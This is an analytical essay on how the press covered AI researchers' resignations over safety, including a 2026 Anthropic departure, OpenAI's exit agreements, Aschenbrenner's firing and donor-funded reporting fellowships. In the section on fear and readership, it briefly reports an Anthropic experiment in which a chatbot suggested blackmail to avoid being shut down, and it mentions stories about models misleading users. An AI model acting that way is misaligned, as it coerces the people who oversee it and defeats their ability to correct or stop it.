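| Claim about Coxon | Support | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| He arranged an exclusive with the Journal | Lambert states it as fact | The Journal's account of when he first made contact |
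| He left two months before his shares vested | His own account to Axios | His start date and Anthropic's vesting rules |
| He was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021 | Goertzel | Newspeak House's own records |
| He received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 | Goertzel, citing the Capital Research Center's reading of filings | The foundation's list of recipients |
| DEY. worked for him | Pirate Wires | A dated contract or a statement from the firm |
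| He asked advocacy groups to spread the post | Lambert's suspicion | The messages themselves |
| The resignation was "an op" for Anthropic | The Daily Wire's inference | Evidence that the company knew of it beforehand |

The critics' interests deserve the same scrutiny. Goertzel's life's work depends on the public accepting AGI. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Such ties do not make the critics' reporting or Coxon's warning wrong.

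### Was the Journal's profile "credulous"?

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who has often criticised the press for spreading panic about technology, emailed the Journal's reporters and called their profile of Coxon "credulous". Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), apparently the same profile in syndication, appeared on 17 September. The headline also called Coxon "the Face of AI Safety". "Anonymous" fairly describes how little known he was, but together with "math geek" it reinforces the image of a technician with no earlier involvement in the cause.

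Readers could expect more checking in later coverage. Stanciuc's report came out within hours of the post, when a reporter could do little more than quote the post accurately and say who had written it. By 17 September, the reporters on a profile had been given nine days, and Goertzel's post about Newspeak House and the scholarship had been public for two.

A profile is about the person, so it should include background that a first-day news story can leave out. If a profile omitted those ties and the arrangement behind the exclusive, "credulous" would be fair. If the reporters examined them and still found Coxon persuasive, Jarvis would be objecting to their conclusion. Quoting Coxon's forecast as his own opinion would not be credulous either, since reporters quote company executives' predictions in the same way.

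The Daily Wire's complaint about the Journal's earlier news story is milder than it sounds, since the reporters had checked how recently Coxon had joined Anthropic and only mentioned it too far down in the story.

### Believing in the danger before taking the job

Goertzel's strongest point is that Coxon probably feared AI before he worked on it. A belief that someone brings to a lab can explain both why they joined and why they left, so outsiders can learn less from the resignation about what happened there.

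Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher who arrives without strong views has a 20% chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year if the lab is reckless and a 2% chance if it is careful. The resignation is 10 times as likely at the reckless lab, so a reader who thought it 50% likely that the lab was reckless should now think it 91% likely. If the researcher was already worried on arrival, the case is closer to the earlier example, in which the reader moved only to 60%. A reader who mistakes a long-worried researcher for a newly alarmed one will therefore be far too confident that the lab is reckless.

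Coxon's background was worth reporting, even for readers who think his warning is correct. But it affects only how much weight his exit should carry as evidence about the companies. It doesn't affect statements that other people can confirm, such as what his colleagues believe, and it doesn't show whether his earlier fear was justified. People who studied a danger before taking a job may also notice signs of it that others miss.

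If Goertzel is right that Coxon joined the labs to change them from within, Coxon's departure also suggests that after three years he thought he couldn't. That is evidence of how much influence a researcher at his level had, but only weak evidence about whether the labs' safety work was good.

### When documents backed the leavers: OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 reporters could check a story from former employees against documents. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose vested shares.

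Kokotajlo was one of the few people who could talk about this, because he had refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His was a greater kind of sacrifice than Coxon's, because he risked shares he had already earned, while Coxon gave up shares he would have received by staying longer. Kokotajlo also knew the terms directly, because OpenAI had presented them to him.

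Sam Altman confirmed on X the next day that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling shares. He said the company had never used it and that he hadn't known about it. On 22 May Vox published a second report based on company documents, including incorporation papers for the entity that handled employees' shares. Altman had signed these papers in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI wide power to take back the shares. The following day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

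The documents proved that the terms existed and that Altman had signed papers containing them. The dispute then shifted from the former employees' credibility to what Altman knew. His signature made his claim of ignorance harder to believe, but he could have signed without reading every clause.

This case also shows how excessive suspicion can mislead reporters. Because the agreement forbade people to mention it, most people who could have corroborated Kokotajlo's account had a strong financial reason to say nothing. A reporter who dropped the story because few former colleagues would confirm it on the record would have mistaken the effect of the agreement for evidence against its existence. Reporters can reasonably ask a former employee for documents, but they should also ask whether the company has made other witnesses afraid to speak.

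### When nobody could show the reason: Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. The Information reported that month, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Readers saw this allegation before they saw his own account.

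Aschenbrenner gave his own version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign governments inadequate, and had sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning, and later told him the memo was a reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. According to him, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared drafts this way.

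OpenAI told The New York Times in July that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". It also rejected his description of the company's security.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agreed on more than the headlines suggested. He accepted that he had sent a document outside the company, and OpenAI accepted that he had raised concerns about security. They disagreed about whether the document was confidential and which act had led to his firing. Both could have contributed, since a company can have a genuine rule and enforce it more strictly against an employee who has annoyed its leaders.

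Aschenbrenner was very well placed to describe what managers had said to him, but poorly placed to know what they had said to one another. He also had an interest in seeming far-sighted, because he was launching an investment firm based on his forecasts about AI. OpenAI had an interest in denying that it punished people who warned its board. The dismissal letter and examples of how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared drafts could help establish why he was fired. Without such evidence, a headline saying he was "fired for leaking" or "fired for raising security concerns" would take one side's account at face value.

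Reporters made more progress on whether Aschenbrenner was right about security. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology, which gave some support to Aschenbrenner's general worry. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before he joined the company, but he had described an incident that took place after he wrote his memo. Either he and OpenAI were describing different incidents or one of them had the order of events wrong. A reporter could check that without deciding why he lost his job.

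## Whether different worries were reported as one called safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets better against foreign governments, Zoë Hitzig objected to its advertising plans, and Jacob Coxon feared that AI would kill everyone. A reporter can call each of these a worry about safety. Critics of this practice say that readers then can't tell what each person was warning about, and mistake several different complaints for one that several people have confirmed.

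### What "safety" covers

People who left AI companies have raised at least six kinds of worry:

- Harm from products: an AI system hurts people in ordinary use, for example by feeding a user's delusions.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to do damage, such as a cyberattack.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it.
- Commercial incentives: the need for revenue, or the wish to beat rivals, pushes a company to break its own rules.
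- Company governance: the wrong people make the decisions, or nobody can overrule them.
- Pace of development: companies build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to make them safe.

Commercial incentives, poor governance and haste make misuse, loss of control and harm from products more likely. Someone can object to those conditions without predicting a particular disaster, but the coverage has often blurred the difference between the objection and the prediction.

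The table gives the reasons that the best-known leavers offered, in their own words where possible.

| Person | Left | Stated reason | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | To "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" | Misuse, loss of control, pace |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | No complaint; he was confident that OpenAI would build safe systems | None stated |
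| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Commercial incentives, governance |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, 2024 | The race towards AGI was "a very risky gamble" | Pace, loss of control |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" | Commercial incentives, harm from products, governance |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | He had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" | Unclear |
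| Tony Wu | xAI, 2026 | "It's time for my next chapter" | None stated |
| Jimmy Ba | xAI, 2026 | "It's time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" | None stated |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | Loss of control, pace, commercial incentives |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | "Sprints from one launch to the next" left too little time for care | Pace, governance |

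Only Hinton, Adler and Coxon gave loss of control as a reason for leaving, although Leike's team had worked on it. Sutskever, Wu and Ba made no complaints, yet all three have appeared in stories about people leaving over safety.

SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reported that Hinton was worried about misuse and wanted researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better. In a post that Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced, he objected that The New York Times had implied he left in order to criticise Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". The Times had made his warning about the technology sound like a complaint about his employer.

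Coxon's warning was also mostly about the AI industry as a whole. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that it was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing". It was therefore more a forecast to put to independent experts than testimony to check against documents.

### February 2026

The departures of February 2026 are the hardest case, because reporters had to explain several exits from three companies within a few days.

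Hitzig gave the most specific reason. In her New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she did not consider advertising immoral and that it could help keep ChatGPT available to people who cannot pay. She objected to basing ads on what users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, because that could allow them to be manipulated in ways nobody yet understands. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles but feared later ones would not. She cited the precedent of Facebook, which had promised users a vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes.

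She proposed three remedies: a surcharge on business customers to pay for free access, an independent board with binding power over the use of personal data, and a trust or cooperative that would control the data in users' interests. None of these would make a very capable AI easier to control, and pausing the training of new models would not remove advertisements. She did not mention extinction. Her worry does count as safety in the sense of harm from products, since she also wrote about users who become dependent on a flattering chatbot.

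Sharma's letter is much harder to classify. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quoted it at length. He wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons," but from many connected crises. In a footnote, he called these a "poly-crisis" and cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", a philosophy that blames humanity's troubles on the loss of a shared understanding of the world. He described pressure in himself, at Anthropic and in society to set aside "what matters most", and said he hoped to study poetry. Anyone who saw only "the world is in peril" beside his job title would naturally assume he meant AI.

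The two xAI co-founders did not sound alarmed in their farewells, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed in *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit*. Ba thanked Elon Musk and predicted that AI would probably begin improving itself within 12 months, which he presented as part of an exciting year. Coxon later treated the same prospect as a reason for alarm. Wu wrote that a small team with AI could "move mountains".

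Reporters found several other possible reasons for the departures. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) called the exact reasons unclear and mentioned xAI's merger with SpaceX and reported disputes about the pace of product development. It also noted that Ba had led both research and safety. His safety role makes his exit look like a safety departure but doesn't show that it was one. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Ba left after tensions over demands to improve the company's models.

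The best evidence of a safety problem at xAI came from two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), one said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever". Neither claimed to know why Wu or Ba had left. Former employees who publicly explained their departures wrote about starting companies, and one complained that all AI labs were building the same thing, which was "boring".

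The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarised Field's reporting, but its headline linked the anonymous complaints to the founders, which Field had not done. The complaints later gained support when Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported in June that the engineer Devin Kim was suing xAI. He alleged that it had dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. xAI may well have neglected safety, but its founders' farewells are not evidence that it did.

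### How the cluster stories handled the differences

The opening of CNN's story blurred the difference between the cases by putting Sharma's "peril" beside Hitzig's warning about manipulation without saying that her warning concerned advertising. Later in the story, CNN gave Hitzig's reason for leaving and noted that the others' reasons were unclear. It also wrote that some departing staff had explicitly warned that their companies were "moving too fast", though none of those it quoted had said so.

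Further down, CNN also stretched the term "existential risks", listing "massive economic upheaval" among those that Hinton warns about. It introduced an executive's post about AI replacing technology workers with the words "doomsday predictions abound". Mass unemployment could be terrible without threatening humanity's survival.

The headline of Tech Brew's *One exit after another* made no claim about motives, and the article said that the reasons for leaving varied. But the same sentence described a "throughline" of people responsible for keeping AI safe "departing over ethical concerns". The article then quoted Ba's remark that 2026 would be a consequential year for the species, and later referred to the "foreboding missives" that had come with the departures, although Ba's post was hardly foreboding.

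The headline of *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), from Scripps News, announced that top researchers were leaving OpenAI and Anthropic and "warning of risks". It left out xAI, the weakest example, but did not specify the risks. The summary line described people "tasked with building safety guardrails". Hitzig, who had just quit OpenAI, only partly fits that description, because she had worked on how the company built and priced its models as well as on its early safety policies.

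The headline of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* wrongly attributed Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" to researchers at both companies, though he worked at only one.

Reporters had enough information that week to distinguish the resignations. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, told Sky News readers that "the moves have little in common" and went through them one by one. He quoted Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, who thought the wave was partly illusory because exits from AI companies now get more press, so people notice more clusters. Shevlin added that fiercer arguments about AI might also be causing more people to leave. But Manthorpe made one mistake when he wrote that Hinton, who warns of existential risk, shared the concerns of Hitzig and Sharma, since Hitzig had not raised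 existential risk.

Stories about one person were usually clearer about the specific worry. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gave the researcher's reason in its headline, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted her "real and imminent" concern with Sharma's vague one. Reporters who cover several resignations together need a term that fits them all, and "safety" is usually the closest.

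Reporting different worries as one also overstates the evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each alarmed exit tripled the odds that a lab was careless. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the exits come from the same lab and concern the same kind of carelessness. In February 2026, the exits of Sharma, Wu and Ba were not evidence of whether OpenAI was careless about losing control of its models, because none of them had been complaining about OpenAI. Hitzig's exit was very little evidence of it.

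### Hinton, Gebru and the complaint about crowding out

An older version of this criticism is that fear of extinction pushed other worries out of the news. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, lost her job there in December 2020. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, reported that the company had asked her to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. Google fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell in 2021.

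When Hinton left Google to worldwide attention in 2023, Mitchell complained that he had not spoken up about Gebru while he had influence there. In a report in Fortune (2023), she accused him of "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography "to worry about something farther off". In *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen quoted Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, who said that women had "rung the AI alarm years ago" and that companies had pushed them out for it.

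Thalen also quoted a social media user who said that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones Gebru had lost her job over. That contradicts Mitchell's view that Hinton skipped over Gebru's warnings. Mitchell's reading fits Hinton's main concern better. Hinton did worry that people would no longer be able to tell what was true, which is close to Gebru's field, but he had changed his mind because of the prospect of AI becoming smarter than people.

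The crowding-out complaint contains three claims:

- Credit: the press treated Hinton as the person who raised the alarm, when others had done so earlier and at greater cost.
- Readers: stories about extinction make the public care less about present harms.
- Agendas: such stories take space in newspapers, money from funders and time from lawmakers that present harms would otherwise get.

The difference in attention in 2023 supports the claim about credit, which concerns fairness. But the press covered Gebru's dismissal at the time, and three weeks after Hinton's exit Fortune ran a story on Gebru's view that AI was a "gold rush". Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested the claim about readers.

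### What extinction headlines did to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, others read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

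The table shows how ratings by people who read extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without this correction, chance alone would make three or four of them look true at the usual 5% threshold.

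| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
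| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the effect was weaker when the third study used a ten-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose, and every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result favours the crowding-out claim. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten less serious, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Judging by that study's published figures, the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The difference may be due to chance or to the change in method, since participants in the second study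 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and those in the third rated all of them.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. Participants also treated existential and immediate risks as distinct in their answers. Readers can evidently tell the two apart, so reporters don't need to combine them for simplicity.

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five headlines immediately after people read them. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and none of their participants was choosing a front page or a research budget. A participant can rate two worries higher at once, but an editor who gives a page to Coxon cannot give the same page to a story about biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments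 as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Gilardi asked only that public debate not be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich.

### Two factions

Reporters can also separate people too sharply. In May 2024, the week Sutskever left OpenAI, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* presented the company's direction as the outcome of a contest. "Doomers" feared AI would wipe out humanity, and "ethicists" warned it would spread lies and discrimination. Axios wrote that both had lost to the accelerationists, who now controlled much of the industry's money.

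This was better than the usual story of two camps, because Axios treated the ethicists as a separate group and said that the dangers they warned about had grown. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* had criticised the two-camp story in 2023 for leaving out the ethicists, who think that present harms matter most. The essay was partly an argument for that third position, since it also treated existential risk as largely a distraction.

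Axios reduced the departures to a fight with a winner, but the people involved did not fit neatly into sides. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman and then joined the campaign to bring him back. Axios itself wrote that Altman could sound like a doomer or an ethicist while acting like an accelerationist. Leike's complaint was about priorities and computing power, and someone could share it without belonging to any faction.

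Readers who accept the idea of a contest may also stop asking whether a warning is true and ask only which side it helps. The verdict did not last either, as the lab employees' statement and the response to Coxon showed two years later.

### When a shared cause justifies one story

Reporters who group departures can reply that the people leaving shared an objection to commercial pressure. Leike wrote about "shiny products" and Hitzig about an "economic engine". Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Fortune (2026). In *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023), Gebru also blamed the pursuit of money. If the same pressure can produce manipulative advertising, biased products and reckless experiments, reporters have good reason to cover the people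 who warned about them in the same article.

That reply works when each person has named the cause, or other evidence connects them to it, and when the article says which harm each of them fears. Leike, Hitzig and Coxon meet this standard. Hitzig and Coxon also reason alike, since both doubt that a company will keep behaving well when it has a strong incentive to stop. Readers can test that argument against companies' records, but they cannot test a general statement that insiders are worried about safety in the same way.

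Sharma fits a story about commercial pressure less well, because he wrote about pressure without saying where it came from. Wu and Ba do not fit it at all. Field's anonymous sources raised a real safety complaint, but one of them blamed Musk's belief that safety amounts to censorship, which is more a conviction than a commercial motive. Both sources also described xAI as struggling to catch up with its rivals, so money may have played a part, but a reporter would need evidence of that before including xAI in the story.

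## Whether the coverage favoured predictions of doom

Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction drew a far larger audience than Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising or David Robinson's complaint about haste. Accelerationists and their political allies think the press helped to bring that about because it favours predictions of doom. Their charge combines four claims:

- Readers: frightening news attracts readers, so editors choose it.
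- Sources: reporters rely on a narrow circle of people tied to effective altruism and the rationalist community.
- Money: donors who worry about AI pay for some of the reporting.
- Plan: the alarm serves somebody's political or commercial plan.

Any of these could be true without the others. An editor who wants readers will run frightening stories without a donor's help, and a donor may want to warn the public without having anything to sell.

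### Whether fear attracts readers

Nirit Weiss-Blatt collected several popular examples in her essay for Freethink. In 2023 Steve Rose of The Guardian wrote that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its article on best-case ones. The investor Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

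A list of successful frightening articles is weak evidence, because nobody publicises the ones that flopped. The Guardian's pair is better evidence because the same paper published articles on both sides of the same subject. If a paper runs one article of each kind and the alarming one gets five times the readers, 83% of the reading is about disaster. A critic who hears mostly about doom may therefore be noticing what people read and share more than what editors commission.

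A change of title made an even larger difference on YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz, who makes films about AI safety. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he found deep in the research paper.

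Frightening messages do not always attract a large audience, however. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

A constant taste for frightening stories cannot by itself explain why the public responded so much more strongly to Coxon's post than to the earlier warnings that Lichtenberg counted. Even Lambert, who wrote that "fear sells", attributed much of the response to the year's events in AI.

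Critics also have to show that editors chose such stories because they attract readers. Ryan Heath, who was at Axios when Weiss-Blatt interviewed him, agreed that negative stories get more clicks but gave accountability as another reason to run them, since congratulating a company holds nobody to account. An editor could choose a resignation story to hold a company to account without caring whether the story mentioned extinction.

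The resources a story takes may matter as much as its popularity. Weiss-Blatt quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who wrote that sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. Resignation posts fit his description because they are public, dramatic and ready to quote. Finding out how much computing power a safety team received takes much longer. Editors under pressure would therefore run more resignation stories than investigations even if they had no preference for predictions of doom.

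Some critics think fear of AI is reasonable but object to how people discussed it. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but described the ten days of conversation after Coxon's post as "absurd and irresponsible".

### A narrow circle of sources

Weiss-Blatt's Freethink essay names three donors whom news stories about AI risk rarely mention: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She credits them with the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk.

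She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community. In 2024 he boasted that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He added that Ilya Sutskever had attended a rationalist workshop in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded.

If Habryka is right, an executive, a safety researcher and a former employee who all fear extinction may have taken the idea from the same forum before any of them saw a powerful model. Their agreement would then be worth little more than one person's opinion, so reporters should be careful about counting them as separate sources. But his boast also weakens the complaint that reporters sought out a fringe, since a reporter who interviewed the heads of the leading companies would have heard the same ideas.

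Weiss-Blatt asks editors to name funders, and also to move beyond the choice between utopia and apocalypse, stop describing AI as if it had human motives, and quote people who offer evidence instead of the loudest pundits. In her review of the documentary *The AI Doc*, she objected that the film placed Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of technology companies, between the utopian and apocalyptic camps. His organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk.

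Viewers could use that fact whether or not they think extinction is likely. The film's sources were fairly broad, though. By her own account, they included Timnit Gebru and other critics concerned with present harms, two enthusiasts for the technology, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Reporters cannot choose who resigns, so the claim that coverage of safety departures favoured predictions of doom is mostly about whom they ask for a second opinion. Sky News called a Cambridge ethicist in February 2026, and reporters covering Geoffrey Hinton's exit quoted critics of his such as Margaret Mitchell. The claim fits the Coxon story better. The most striking support for his warning came from Anthropic employees, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

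*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Scott Alexander is a leading figure in the rationalist community, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Moskovitz's foundation. Critics can fairly examine the survey's wording and who chose to answer, but the worry clearly extends beyond the circle.

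The Philadelphia Inquirer, however, reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to humanity. This is compatible with the survey, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of eventual catastrophe and still doubt that it is close. A reporter who cited the survey to support Coxon's fear of extinction by the end of the decade would be overstating its findings.

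Reporters can also benefit from being close to these movements. Kelsey Piper, who revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, has been open about her involvement in effective altruism. Readers were entitled to know about it, but the company's documents confirmed her story.

### The Tarbell fellowships

The strongest evidence that donors pay for AI coverage concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022 that pays the salaries of early-career reporters while they work in established newsrooms. Tani (2025) brought the arrangement to wide attention in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*.

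The dispute began with an NBC News story in autumn 2025 about legal threats OpenAI had made against non-profits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the groups it mentioned, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter but did not object to the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

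Tani reported that Time had taken four fellows over several years and that Bloomberg, The Information and the Los Angeles Times had taken others. The Verge treated its fellows much like junior employees. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said that fellows answered to the newsroom's editors and not to Tarbell, but none would discuss it on the record. Tani disclosed that Semafor itself had hosted a fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

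Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Its largest donor is Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The foundation's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said it had no involvement in decisions about coverage. She was previously executive editor of Time, one of the host newsrooms. Her career shows how closely connected the people in this field are, but it is not evidence of interference.

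Tani thought that fellows had produced newsworthy stories, including some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think carefully before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view, because public trust in the media was already low.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the articles that the 2025 fellows had written and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The programme had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

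The Washington Examiner's own examples do not look much like a campaign about extinction. They include chatbots that might encourage self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' electricity use. Only the stories about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends come close to loss of control. The Examiner treated all of these as concerns of effective altruists, merging different worries, as other outlets had done with the word "safety". It also did not compare the fellows' work with that of other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have chosen similar subjects without a grant.

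Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* made a better argument in a much more hostile tone. Tarbell also gives grants for individual articles, which Dossier put at more than $7,600 on average and up to $20,000. Tarbell says in its defence that an independent panel scores the applications, staff do not see articles before publication, and every funded article carries a disclosure. Dossier replied that a funder that can choose which articles to fund has no need to edit them, and that Tarbell's own staff make the final choice when the judges disagree.

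Tarbell's assurances about what happens after an award don't fully answer this objection. If newspapers would publish ten AI stories in a hypothetical month, five of them about risks, and grants paid for three more about risks, the share about risks would rise from 50% to 62%, even if every article were accurate and no donor changed a word. Dossier says that Tarbell's guidance steers applicants towards subjects such as safety pledges, so this selection effect may matter more for stories about lab promises than for those about resignations.

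The effect of grants also depends on what newsrooms would have done without them. Grants partly correct the bias towards cheap stories if they pay for investigations that newsrooms wanted but could not afford, but they change what newsrooms cover if they displace other reporting.

Neither the Washington Examiner nor Dossier named a resignation story funded by Tarbell. The host newsrooms they listed did not include the Wall Street Journal, Axios or Fortune, which published some of the most prominent reports on Coxon. The Tarbell dispute therefore explains very little of the attention Coxon received, though it is a good reason to demand disclosure, which NBC should have included from the start.

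### David Sacks and the "orchestrated" resignation

David Sacks has been the most prominent person to claim that the alarm is part of a plan. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by winning rules that large firms can afford to follow but start-ups cannot.

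The investor Reid Hoffman replied that Anthropic was "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in the company. Sacks was not impartial either, since he came to government from a venture capital firm and wanted AI companies to face little regulation.

That November Sacks extended the accusation to the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Weiss-Blatt's finding that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk, and called the sum "propaganda money". But some of the money paid for technical research, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total does not measure spending on publicity. He also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show what effect the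 donors had.

Roytburg quoted Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, as replying that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires discuss. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If donors had been trying to make the public fear extinction, they had had little success. Adelstein also argued that a risk can be real even if wealthy people take it seriously.

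Sacks was no longer the White House's AI adviser when Coxon resigned. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of him, he left that post on 26 March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In mid-September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him as saying "I think this is becoming a panic".

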